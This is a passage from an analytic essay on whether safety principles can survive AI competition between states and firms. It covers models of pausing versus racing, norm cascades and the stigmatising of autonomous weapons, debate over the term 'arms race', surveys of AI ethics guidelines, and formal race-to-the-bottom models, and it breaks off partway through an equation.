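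Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, calculate how bad a loss of control must be before states prefer to pause. (Dung is a co-author, and two others work at the Future of Life Institute, which called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025.) In their model, two states each choose once between racing and pausing. A racer that wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, and a state that pauses has none. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both sides *C*. If its rival pauses, a state should also pause when

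*C* ≥ *W*(1 − *P*)(1 − exp(−*B*))/(1 − *s*) − 1

Here *s* is the racer's chance of avoiding catastrophe, 0.85, and *P* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice. *B* is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − *s*)/*σ*, where *σ* measures how much luck affects who wins. The paper describes *σ* as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas somebody always wins.

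For evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all contest (*P* = 0.5, *W* = 1), with *σ* at 0.1, both race when *C* is below about 1.6. A mutual pause becomes stable at that threshold, where catastrophe is about 1.6 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. From there until *C* reaches about 8.9, the states are in an assurance game. Above 8.9, each would pause even if the other raced. Reducing the winner's advantage to 0.7 lowers the first threshold to about 0.8.

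A race between unequal rivals is harder to stop. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both make the same choice, it will match a pause however small *C* is, because it has little to gain by hurrying. The laggard will match a pause only if *C* is at least 3.6, since cutting corners is its best hope of catching up.

The argument holds only if both governments act as single rational players and believe that the danger is this large. Pausing must also remove the danger without ending the contest, because a state that pauses in the model can still win. The result therefore supports a mutual slowdown better than a permanent ban. The model leaves out secret cheating, and Roussel and colleagues accept that weak verification could defeat even a moratorium that was in both states' interest.

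The paper's evidence that governments increasingly fear losing control of AI is weaker. It includes an open letter with more than 30,000 signatures, polls of Americans, the declaration on AI risks that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park in 2023, and new national safety institutes. But a government can pay for a safety institute and still fear its rival more than the technology. The paper itself concludes that competition still dominates.

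### Whether AI is too useful to restrain

Sceptics reply that earlier arms control is a poor guide because AI is useful for almost everything. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) contrasts it with chemical and biological weapons, which are unreliable and hard to control, and with nuclear weapons, which bring little economic benefit. AI offers military and economic advantages that strengthen each other, and its wide availability is a further obstacle to controlling it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), which supports arms control, gives three reasons for the failure to agree on verification for the ban on biological weapons, all of which also apply to AI: the mix of governments and private companies involved, the worldwide spread of research capability, and the civilian uses of most of the technology.

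Supporters of narrow rules answer that nobody needs to ban AI. Lamberth and Scharre compare such a ban to a nineteenth-century promise to fight without industry. States of that period did not restrict chemistry or engines, but they did restrict particular weapons, such as exploding bullets. Their limits on submarines and aircraft failed because the rules did not suit the way those weapons were used in war, not because the weapons were hard to define. A rule on nuclear launch would similarly leave factories, hospitals and most of the army free to use AI. The argument is weaker for autonomous weapons, because the software that lets a civilian drone recognise a person can also help a weapon find one.

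It hardly helps with superintelligence, since states would have to give up the general capability along with its economic rewards. Supporters of a limit must rely instead on the small number of developers and the large quantities of computing hardware they need. Lamberth and Scharre think that restrictions on advanced chips could work even if some chips leaked, because a cheater would need so many. But developers keep finding ways to get the same results with less computing power. From 2012 to 2021, the amount needed to reach a given standard in image recognition halved every nine months. Governments would have to keep lowering any limit on computing power, and rivals would have to agree on each reduction.

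## The view that norms change what states and firms want

Tables like those above treat each side's preferences as fixed, so an army always wants the better weapon and a company always wants the bigger market. Constructivists, political scientists who study how shared ideas shape what governments want, think norms can change those preferences. Officials can become ashamed to use a weapon they once regarded as ordinary, and using it can come to lose them votes at home and allies abroad.

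If breaking a rule lowers a side's payoff by *s*, then in the prisoner's dilemma set out earlier, racing alone is worth 4 − *s* instead of 4, and racing against a racing rival is worth 2 − *s* instead of 2. Once *s* exceeds 1, holding back is better whatever the rival does, so restraint needs neither trust nor the threat of retaliation. This is a stronger claim than Schelling's, because a state would keep the rule even against an enemy that could not retaliate in kind. But condemnation may fade once everyone is breaking the rule. If it disappears, mutual racing is worth 2 again and the game becomes an assurance game.

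### From a few campaigners to general habit

In 1998 Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink set out the best-known account of how norms spread, dividing the process into emergence, cascade and internalisation.

While a norm is emerging, a few people, called norm entrepreneurs, try to persuade governments that a familiar practice is wrong. After seeing the battle of Solferino in 1859, Henry Dunant of Geneva helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders that captured medical staff and supplies were not spoils of war. Campaigners also need an organisation to work through, and words that make people see the practice differently. Opponents of "female circumcision" made little progress until they called it mutilation and campaigned against it as violence against women.

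A cascade begins once enough states have accepted the norm. Finnemore and Sikkink wrote that this tipping point rarely comes before about a third of all states have accepted it, and that some states matter more than others. A state is critical if the norm cannot achieve its purpose without it, as a major weapons producer may be to a ban on those weapons. But not every state has to join. The landmine ban spread without the United States. Adoption can also speed up, as it did with women's suffrage. Twenty states adopted it between 1848 and 1930, all under strong pressure from suffrage organisations at home. Some 48 followed in the next twenty years, including countries whose governments faced no such pressure.

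Governments join a norm cascade partly because they want to belong. Leaders like others to think well of them, and citizens judge their government partly by what other countries say about it, so foreign criticism can weaken a leader at home. Other states may also impose sanctions or offer rewards.

Once a norm is internalised, people stop arguing about it. Few people now debate whether women should vote, for example. Many norms are never internalised, but habit helps, and so does professional training, which teaches doctors, soldiers and lawyers early on what people in their jobs do not do.

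By numbers alone, support for a rule against autonomous weapons has passed the tipping point, which would be about 64 of the 193 members of the United Nations. In 2020 Human Rights Watch counted 30 countries that wanted a ban (*Human Rights Watch eyes treaty banning 'killer robots'*, The Star, 2020). By September 2026, 76 states supported moving to negotiations (Human Rights Watch, 2026). Seventy of them were parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the 1980 treaty whose 128 parties discuss the subject in Geneva. At the CCW conference that November, more than 95 countries spoke in favour of a treaty, according to a count by the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, cited by Anews.

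These figures measure different things. A government can want talks without wanting a ban, and can want either without having accepted the norm.

Several critical states are also missing. ABC Color's *CICR lamenta falta de consenso para negociar acuerdo vinculante de armas autónomas* (2026) names Russia, the United States and Israel as the main opponents of a binding instrument, and the November conference left open whether any eventual rules would be binding. In the General Assembly's disarmament committee, 161 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons in 2024, according to Stop Killer Robots, and 163 backed one in October 2026. With so many states already in favour, support could grow little except among the opponents.

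In Finnemore and Sikkink's scheme, this norm is late in the emergence stage and may stay there. They admitted that scholars had no theory of why norms reach a tipping point and could not predict when one would.

The CCW decides by consensus, so one state can stop the norm from becoming law there. Human Rights Watch (2022) therefore urged supporters to negotiate elsewhere, as they had for earlier disarmament treaties. The success of such a treaty would depend on an uncertain norm cascade, because the states whose weapons matter most could ignore it until social pressure reached them. According to Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons*, other policymakers would accept non-binding steps as part of a longer process of building norms, while their critics fear that a modest result would rule out a stronger one.

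### Making a weapon shameful

Stigma is one way to raise *s*. In *Norms and Deterrence*, Price and Tannenwald asked why states had so rarely used gas and nuclear weapons, even against enemies that could not reply in kind. They concluded that fear of retaliation explained only part of this restraint, and that moral prohibitions were a necessary part of the explanation.

Stigma starts with classification. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald 2005) describes how a United Nations commission in 1948 defined "weapons of mass destruction" as a category separate from conventional arms. The distinction did not follow from the number of deaths, since the conventional firebombing of Tokyo had probably killed more people than the Hiroshima bomb did immediately.

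Once people accept a category of forbidden weapons, leaders may avoid those weapons because they fear sanctions or their own voters. They may also avoid them because they see their governments as civilised and believe that civilised governments do not use them. But attention to forbidden weapons can make others seem acceptable, including some that do more damage.

Stigma also changes what seems practical. An army that does not expect to use a weapon has less reason to train with it and looks for alternatives. Later observers may then attribute its restraint to poor preparation or to having an alternative, although the stigma helped produce both. Price and Tannenwald repeat Schelling's story about a 1970s proposal to generate clean electricity by exploding tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. American arms controllers and energy analysts dismissed it without argument, as if the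 objections were too obvious to mention.

Campaigners are trying to attach the same kind of stigma to machines that kill. The name "killer robots" already sets them apart from other weapons. Since 2018 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, has called weapons that could target people by themselves "morally repugnant and politically unacceptable" (Human Rights Watch, 2021). In August 2026 he and Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line" (ABC News, *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*).

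Their red line is machines targeting people. Cordula Droege of the ICRC said in November that the aim was to set "red lines that should never be crossed", not to ban every autonomous weapon, according to The News International's *AI weapons could soon be impossible to control, Red Cross warns*. An army could therefore still use a system that shoots down missiles automatically, subject to other limits, while the stigma would fall on the use that most people find repellent.

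A norm against autonomous weapons has a good chance of spreading. According to research that Finnemore and Sikkink cite, campaigns spread most easily when they concern bodily harm to vulnerable people and the cause is obvious. Stop Killer Robots has recently tried a broader approach. Its *Annual Report 2025* describes a "pipeline of harm" that begins with the collection of personal data without consent and ends with a weapon. This may attract people who care about privacy, but it makes the connection between cause and injury less direct.

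Autonomous weapons are harder to stigmatise than gas in one respect. Gas leaves recognisable injuries, but an autonomous drone causes the same injuries as a remotely piloted one. Public information does not always show how much a human was involved in an attack, as Anews notes, so a government can often deny that it used an autonomous weapon.

Repeated practice may also work against the campaigners. Tannenwald argues that years of not using nuclear weapons, for whatever reason, created an obligation not to use them. By a similar process, autonomous weapons could come to seem ordinary after years of use. Campaigners quoted in Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) therefore wanted negotiations before the weapons "become entrenched in military practice". The ICRC makes the same case by pointing to blinding lasers, which states banned before armies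 used them widely.

In *Unthinkable and Tragic*, Dolan (2013) argues that a conflict between norms can make leaders willing to violate even an established taboo. The paper examines General George Marshall's 1945 proposal to use chemical weapons against the Japanese. A commander who believed that an autonomous weapon would save his own soldiers would face a similar conflict of duties.

### The race to the top

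Companies also depend on their reputations. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that a careful AI company can use this to improve its rivals' conduct. It can publish safety techniques for them to adopt and show that responsible practices are possible. If those practices attract talent, rivals have a reason to copy them.

Amodei's main example is recruitment. He writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because of some responsible practice X, and he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few do, the other companies almost always "become much more interested in X". Customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect. Amodei compares the process to Adam Smith's invisible hand and thinks people underestimate it. He concedes that the race to the bottom is "very real", and that a company can pull others up more strongly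 when it is ahead, although being ahead also speeds up the whole field.

The evidence is thin. Amodei tells the recruiting story without naming a practice, a company that copied it or the number of recruits involved, and nobody outside Anthropic has checked it. He also runs a company that benefits from a reputation for responsibility. A rival that becomes interested in a practice may not adopt it, and one that does may be responding to a regulator or a large customer. A better test would be to take a named practice, establish when each company adopted it and whether departing candidates had mentioned it, and see which companies kept it when it became expensive.

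Copying also reduces the reward, because a practice attracts recruits partly by making a company different from its rivals. Once every rival has the practice, a company has a commercial reason to keep it only if the loss of staff and customers from being the first to drop it would cost more than the practice does. This is more likely for cheap practices, so one would expect safety reports to spread faster than delays to profitable models. In the same essay, Amodei also proposes legislation rather than relying on example alone.

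### Whether states only promise what they would do anyway

If actors mainly adopt rules they find easy to follow, their compliance is weak evidence that norms influence their behavior. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* They were responding to Abram Chayes, Antonia Chayes and other scholars who had found that states generally keep their agreements with little enforcement. Those scholars attributed most breaches to vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances.

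Downs and colleagues imagine a school board member who wants to know whether orchestras need rehearsals. She attends fifteen concerts in her district, which has cut rehearsals by 75%, and fifteen in a district that has not. She hears about the same number of mistakes in both and concludes rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras that rehearse less may have chosen easier music. States also choose their treaties, and rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

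To compare treaties fairly, we therefore need to know how difficult they are. Downs and colleagues call this the "depth of cooperation" and measure it by how far a treaty moves states from what they would have done without it. In their model, two countries start with tariffs of 100%. The threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a 5% cut, but even the threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37%, because deeper cuts increase the temptation to cheat faster than they increase the treaty's benefits.

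They find that many successful treaties required little change. SALT II, a nuclear agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, left room for their arsenals to grow by 50–70%. Most cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. Tankers far exceeded early limits on oil discharges, but their owners complied almost perfectly with a later rule requiring separate ballast tanks. That rule let ports detain ships without the right certificate, and each day of detention cost the operator about $20,000.

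This objection weakens any argument based on the number of supporters. Some of the countries asking for a treaty on autonomous weapons may have none to give up, and a company can promise safety tests it already runs.

Price and Tannenwald reject the claim that taboos only forbid what states already did not want to do. They reply that armed forces often judged both gas and nuclear weapons useful, and that people who now call them useless are relying on hindsight. Tannenwald adds that the nuclear taboo grew partly against the wishes of the United States, which wanted to remain free to use its weapons. The orchestra analogy fits this case badly, because the United States did not choose the taboo. But it kept its arsenal and continued to defend the legality of using it, so the taboo restrained American governments without making them renounce the weapon.

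Downs and colleagues' way of measuring depth also has a problem. They suggest comparing a treaty with the situation when states signed it, or with the trend just before. If years of campaigning had already changed what governments wanted, the treaty would look shallow and the method would miss the change. The early cuts in ozone-destroying chemicals could mean that the Montreal Protocol did little, or that growing concern had changed behaviour before the treaty took effect.

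Downs and colleagues partly accept this view. They acknowledge that some deep agreements lack enforcement, such as the START treaty, which cut nuclear warheads by about 40%. They doubt that START was as deep as it looks, because the Soviet political system behind the earlier build-up had disappeared, but that was itself a change in what a state wanted. They also write that changes in ideas, technology, prices and domestic politics have produced more cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. Their remaining objection is that policymakers know far more about punishing cheats than about deliberately changing preferences. The slow pace of norm change is a further difficulty for anyone who expects superintelligence soon. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to reach its tipping point, and the campaign against violence against women, which Finnemore and Sikkink give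 as a fast example, took nearly twenty.

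## The view that the race and the shared principles are both overstated

The first three views disagree about whether principles can survive a race. People who hold the fourth view doubt the question's premises. Some say "arms race" is the wrong name for what armies are doing with AI, and that using it makes matters worse. Others say the principles were never firm or universal enough for competition to destroy.

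### Whether military AI is an arms race

In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021), Paul Scharre, who co-wrote the CNAS work on arms control, argued against the term "arms race". He said AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon, and in the long run may add more to national power through civilian productivity than through weapons. He cited the industrial revolution as a precedent. Between 1830 and 1890, output per head more than doubled in Britain and Germany but rose only 7% in Russia, which industrialised late.

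Scharre's main argument was that military spending on AI was too small to count as an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, which requires abnormally fast growth in the military spending of two or more countries at once, caused by their rivalry and not by domestic politics. Wallace put normal growth at 4–5% a year after inflation, and growth in an arms race at more than 10%, sometimes reaching 20–25%. Scharre accepted that the United States and China might meet Wallace's other conditions, such as having roughly comparable capabilities. But Bloomberg Government had found only about $5 billion of AI research in the Pentagon's 2020 budget, or 0.7% of the total.

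In October 2025 Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez that AI's share was still about 1%, relying on a Bloomberg estimate that was a couple of years old. "That's not even a priority," he said. He preferred the term "adoption competition". He estimated that the best American and Chinese laboratories were 6 to 12 months apart, while the American military was 5 to 10 years behind both. A small lead in the laboratory would therefore matter less than learning to use the technology.

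Scharre still saw dangers in military AI. In the 2021 article he described a security dilemma in which each side automates more because the other might react faster, until commanders can no longer control the fighting. He also feared that armies would skip tests, as the Pentagon did with the V-22 Osprey aircraft. Under pressure to meet a schedule, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow problem, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, so a military can evidently neglect safety without pressure from a foreign rival.

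### The Pentagon's plans in 2026

Scharre's figures are out of date, at least as a guide to what the Pentagon wants. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2027 Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) requested $102.5 billion for "next generation technology and autonomy", about 7% of a total request of $1.45 trillion. Drones would get $53.6 billion and government-owned AI infrastructure $46 billion. The budget of the group that develops autonomous warfare would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon officials broadly detail $55 billion drone plan under DAWG* (2026).

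The 7% is not directly comparable with Scharre's 0.7%, which covered only AI research. The drone money includes $14.4 billion for defences against drones and $13.5 billion for logistics, such as leased sites and containers. Without those two items, the share falls to about 5%, which is still several times Scharre's figure.

Congress has not agreed to spend this money. The administration put almost all of it into a separate $350 billion bill that could pass the Senate by simple majority. The House Appropriations Committee called this plan "risky and uncoordinated" and gave the autonomous warfare group $1 billion (MeriTalk's *House Panel Advances $1.1T FY 2027 Defense Spending Bill*). The Senate committee's version has $6.2 billion for drones and counter-drone systems, including an additional $3 billion for the group (MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding*).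 On 5 December 2026 Russell Vought, the White House budget director, acknowledged that the separate bill would probably not pass, although he still hoped to reach the same total through "different vehicles" (Defense Daily's *Vought Says Reconciliation No Longer A Path*). Even the House committee's $1 billion would more than quadruple the group's budget, but it would be less than 0.1% of military spending.

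An arms race under Wallace's definition also requires a second country. China announced a 7.2% increase in its defence budget each year from 2023 to 2025, which is above his normal range but below his threshold. Official figures leave out some military spending and do not show how much goes to AI, so they cannot establish whether China meets the definition.

It is also unclear whether rivalry drives the American plans. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 uses the phrase "AI arms race", but its six unclassified pages never mention China. The Pentagon attributes the race to the pace of innovation in the American private sector, and plans to draw on the "hundreds of billions" of dollars that private investors are putting into AI. Most of that money pays for civilian products. Scharre pointed out in 2021 that counting private investment would make the sums larger but the word "arms" less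 accurate.

The Pentagon's strategy fits Scharre's phrase "adoption competition" better. It calls adoption rates "decisive variables" and aims to give AI models to three million staff. But if the Pentagon succeeds, part of Scharre's argument will fail. A laboratory's six-month lead matters little when an army is five years behind, but it matters a good deal if the army installs new models within 30 days of release, as the strategy requires.

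Other writers still use the old term. The historian Niall Ferguson (2026) describes two "barely controlled AI races", one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. Peter Quaranto, writing for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, opposes racing but says that the United States, China and others are "actively racing", and cites armed robots that China displayed at an exercise. Neither relies on a spending threshold. The evidence up to December 2026 does not establish an AI arms race under Wallace's definition, but it arguably does under a looser one, in which rivals hurry to field weapons because they fear each other. The looser sense matters more for the survival of principles, because fear can lead an army to skip a test whatever share of its budget goes to AI.

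### How talk of a race can cause one

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then both at Cambridge, warned in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that the rhetoric of an AI race was dangerous even without a real race. Either could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. They accepted that the rhetoric had some basis, since companies were already competing for scarce researchers and China had announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI. They asked researchers to describe AI in ways that would encourage cooperation.

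Ó hÉigeartaigh has since gone further, calling the story of a US-China race for global dominance largely "a fiction" in a passage that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* reproduces. He argues that a race needs two competitors trying to win, but that the stronger versions of the story come almost entirely from the West. In *China isn’t racing to artificial general intelligence*, he contrasts China's long-term development goals with Silicon Valley's pursuit of superintelligence.

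The argument that talk of an AI race creates one has two stages. The first is that such talk changes policy at home, and politicians have used it to argue against restrictions on AI. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* recounts that Ted Cruz, announcing a Senate hearing in 2025, said the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. According to Lawfare, Vice President J. D. Vance has warned that a pause for safety could leave Americans "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control. The Wire China reports that companies have used the same argument to ask for energy projects, an end to state regulation and access to copyrighted data.

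A claim can be true even if a company profits from it, and Cruz might have opposed regulation even if he could not cite China as a reason. The Biden administration's controls on chip exports are better evidence that competition with China affects policy. The Wire China reports that a wish to keep ahead of China in artificial general intelligence helped to motivate them. Lobbying by the chip industry cannot explain the controls, because they cost American firms sales.

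In the second stage, the rival hears the story and begins to race. The evidence for this is much weaker, since the warning about China in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* is only a prediction. To show that the story made China race, a historian would need to find Chinese decisions caused by American statements rather than by American export controls, military programmes or the technology itself.

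There are also fewer critics than the number of publications suggests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which traces the story to technology executives, draws mainly on a paper that Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reached a related conclusion from a review of the academic and policy literature. It attributes the "cold war" framing largely to officials and commentators who treat AI as a matter of national security because it has both civilian and military uses.

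Some critics also deny that the race has a prize. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* argues that AI models are becoming interchangeable. In 2025 the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month, and in April 2026 four of the six most-used models on OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many developers' models, were Chinese. These figures are good evidence against a lasting commercial monopoly, but they do not refute Aschenbrenner, who expects the decisive lead to come later, once AI systems improve themselves. And Chinese companies this close to the American leaders are plainly competing hard, whether or not they are aiming for superintelligence.

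### What surveys of AI guidelines found

The second challenge concerns the principles. If governments and companies never agreed on anything definite, competition cannot have destroyed their agreement.

Anna Jobin, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena coded the ethical principles in 84 documents to test how much they agreed, in *The Global Landscape of AI Ethics Guidelines* (2019). Transparency appeared in 73 of them, justice or fairness in 68, responsibility and avoiding harm in 60 each, and privacy in 47. No principle appeared in all 84. The documents also differed over what each principle meant, why it mattered, whom it applied to and how to put it into practice. "Transparency" could mean publishing code, explaining a decision to the person affected, or telling people they were dealing with a machine.

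Later surveys found similar themes. *Principled Artificial Intelligence* (2020), by Jessica Fjeld and colleagues at Harvard, examined 36 prominent documents and found fairness and non-discrimination in all of them, but human control of technology in only 69%. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2023), by Nicholas Kluge Corrêa and colleagues, sorted the contents of 200 documents into 17 principles. Transparency, safety and fairness were among the most common.

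In both of the larger surveys, most of the documents came from Europe and North America, and Jobin and colleagues noted how few came from Africa or South and Central America. The high counts therefore show agreement among the organisations that publish guidelines, not among the world's people. Counting mentions also gives a company's one-line promise the same weight as a principle that 193 governments negotiated.

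The philosopher Brent Mittelstadt argued in *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019) that even full agreement would achieve little. Many AI guidelines resemble the principles of medical ethics, but he thought such principles could work in medicine because it had four things that AI development lacked. Doctors share an aim, the patient's health, and owe the patient a duty, whereas developers mostly answer to their employers. Doctors can also learn what good conduct looks like from their profession's long history. Medicine has established methods, such as ethics committees, for turning principles into decisions. A doctor who breaks the rules can lose the right to practise.

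If Mittelstadt is right, principles would fail even if companies had no competitors, because nothing connects the principles to daily work. Competition still contributes, since developers put their employers first partly because the employers need to make money. But hospitals and drug companies compete too, so in his view the more important factor is whether institutions hold individuals accountable for their conduct.

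### Whether the same words mean the same thing

A principle such as fairness can be ambiguous even within one country. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that COMPAS, a program that American courts used to predict reoffending, wrongly labelled Black defendants high-risk about twice as often as white ones. The program's maker replied that a high score meant about the same chance of reoffending for either group. The two sides were using different definitions of fairness, and researchers soon proved that an imperfect program generally cannot satisfy both.

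Suppose that 50 of 100 people in one group will reoffend, and 20 of 100 in another. A program that predicts reoffending flags 50 people in the first group and 20 in the second. In both groups, 70% of the flags are correct, and the program flags 70% of those who will reoffend. But it also flags 15 of the 50 people in the first group who will not reoffend (30%), and only 6 of the 80 in the second (7.5%). If a guideline merely requires fairness, a court using the program still has to choose which of these measures to apply.

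Differences between countries add to the problem. *Confucius, Cyberpunk and Mr. Science* (2022), by Pascale Fung and Hubert Etienne, compares the 2019 guidelines of a Chinese government committee with those of the European Union's expert group. They found different ethical approaches behind similar lists of concepts, and their main example was privacy, which has a different meaning in each text. The two texts overlap on fairness, since both call for equal opportunity and the removal of bias from data and algorithms. But the European text also includes a person's ability to contest a decision and obtain redress, which the Chinese principle of fairness does not mention.

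"Human control" is even less settled. Campaigners want "meaningful human control" over the use of force. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and Scharre told Rodriguez that keeping humans "in the loop", though popular with senior officers, is not official American policy. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, China limited its concern to weapons that met several conditions, one being that nobody could stop them once they had started. A weapon with an off switch would fall outside that definition, yet could still have far less human control than campaigners want. These differences probably reflect military interests more than culture, since the American and European positions also differ.

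### What vague agreement can still achieve

Defenders of the principles reply that agreement has to start somewhere. The Nuffield Foundation's *Ethical and Societal Implications of Data and AI* calls agreement on shared values and high-level principles "an important step". The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 was general and not binding, but it led to two binding covenants that governments adopted in 1966 and that took effect in 1976. This precedent shows that vague texts can become firmer, but not that they usually do, and the 28 years it took is slow compared with the pace of AI development.

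Another reply is that people can agree on what to do without agreeing why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called such cases "incompletely theorized agreements". Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues applied the idea to AI in *Overcoming Barriers to Cross-cultural Cooperation in AI Ethics and Governance* (2020), arguing that misunderstanding obstructs cooperation between cultures more than fundamental disagreement does. A Chinese general and an American one might both insist on a human decision before a nuclear launch, the Chinese general to preserve the party's command of the army and the American to preserve the president's. This answers the cultural objection when the parties can describe the practice precisely, but it doesn't help with a word like "fairness" until they have chosen a measure.

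Vagueness and competition may also not be separate explanations. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* argues that talk of an arms race reduces international efforts to "toothless statements of principle", because governments will not sign anything that might slow them down. If so, competition weakened the texts while diplomats were drafting them, before anyone could break them. That could explain the gaps over "human control", where armies have the most to lose from a precise definition. It is a poor explanation for the confusion over fairness, which arose in American courtrooms with no foreign rival involved.

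## Models and experiments on whether restraint loses

The first two views disagree about whether a side that holds back must lose to one that does not. Real AI races are too few and too secret to settle this, so researchers have built mathematical models, watched volunteers and language models race each other in games, and asked members of the public how they would react to a rival's weapons.

### How much safety competing teams give up

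Roussel and colleagues credit *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) with the first formal model of a race to the bottom in AI. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

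A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. The team does not care who wins when *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one of them lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning in place of a rival is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ*. It also makes a disaster more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway, which costs it *ε*/*n*. The gain and the cost balance when

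*s* = *μ*/(*en*)

The risk of disaster is therefore 1 − *μ*/(*en*), or zero if *μ* is at least *en*. More teams and more enmity both increase it. A larger *μ* reduces it, because skill then counts for more than cutting corners.

Teams behave differently when they know more. A team that knows only its own capability takes fewer precautions the weaker it is. If everyone's capability is public, the leader considers only the team in second place. With a lead of *Δ* it sets its safety at *Δ*/*e* (or at 1, if that is lower), the point at which the runner-up no longer gains by cutting its own safety to overtake. A narrow lead therefore leaves little room for safety. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster when *μ* is 2:

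| | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In every row, the risk is lowest when teams know the least. Armstrong and colleagues found this surprising and called it a case in which people would be better off not knowing. They also suggested that teams merge, share discoveries and agree on common aims, since halving enmity reduces the risk in every column where it is above zero.

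Two of these patterns reverse at low enmity. When *e* is 0.1, two teams face a risk of about 10% if each knows only its own capability, but 5% if both capabilities are public. Five teams that know only their own capabilities face a risk of about 3%, lower than for two, because only weak teams cut much safety and the best of five is seldom weak. Low enmity in this sense could describe bitter rivals who are very afraid of the technology, since an *e* of 0.1 means that the drop in value from defeat to disaster is nine times the drop from victory to defeat.

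The finding about information also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. In their model two states have performance levels *k*₁ and *k*₂, again capability minus safety, and the first state wins with probability

exp(*mk*₁)/(exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂))

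The number *m* measures how decisive a lead is. A state that is half a point ahead wins 62% of the time if *m* is 1 and 99% of the time if *m* is 10. In the limit of infinite *m*, the better performer always wins, as in the earlier model.

Publishing both sides' capabilities makes states compete less if they discover they are far apart, but makes them cut safety drastically if they discover they are close. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that the first effect is usually stronger, so public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads are highly decisive. Their historical example is the atomic bomb. American officials did not know how far Germany had got, which helped to put speed ahead of safety. Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that Germany would fail.

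Whether a wide gap is safe depends on how hostile the two sides are. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a laggard facing a moderately hostile rival does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues' summary of that work, a wider gap increases the danger between bitter enemies. Consistent with this, Roussel and colleagues found that a laggard is harder to persuade to pause than a leader.

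These results are about how much safety competitors sacrifice, and they suggest that a careful team can lose to a careless one of similar skill. They cannot show whether restraint could last, because in both the Oxford model and its revision, each side chooses its safety level once and cannot observe the other's choice and respond to it.

### Racing and pacing over time

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can change speed at any moment, from 0 (pausing) to 1 (racing). A safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can cope with, rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below it. Once the more capable firm passes it, a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits can happen at any time, at a rate *λ* called the hazard. A hazard of 0.1 a year means about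 a 9.5% chance of disaster over a year spent above the threshold.

A firm's profit grows at rate *α* as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate *β* as its rival's does. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both firms profit when both advance. Suppose they start level, exactly at the threshold, and the hazard above it is constant. If both race, their profits grow at rate *α* − *β* until disaster ends them. If both pace, meaning that they advance only as fast as the threshold, their profits grow at the lower rate *g*(*α* − *β*) and there is no danger. With a discount rate of *r*, each unit of starting profit is worth

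- 1/(*r* − (*α* − *β*) + *λ*) if both race
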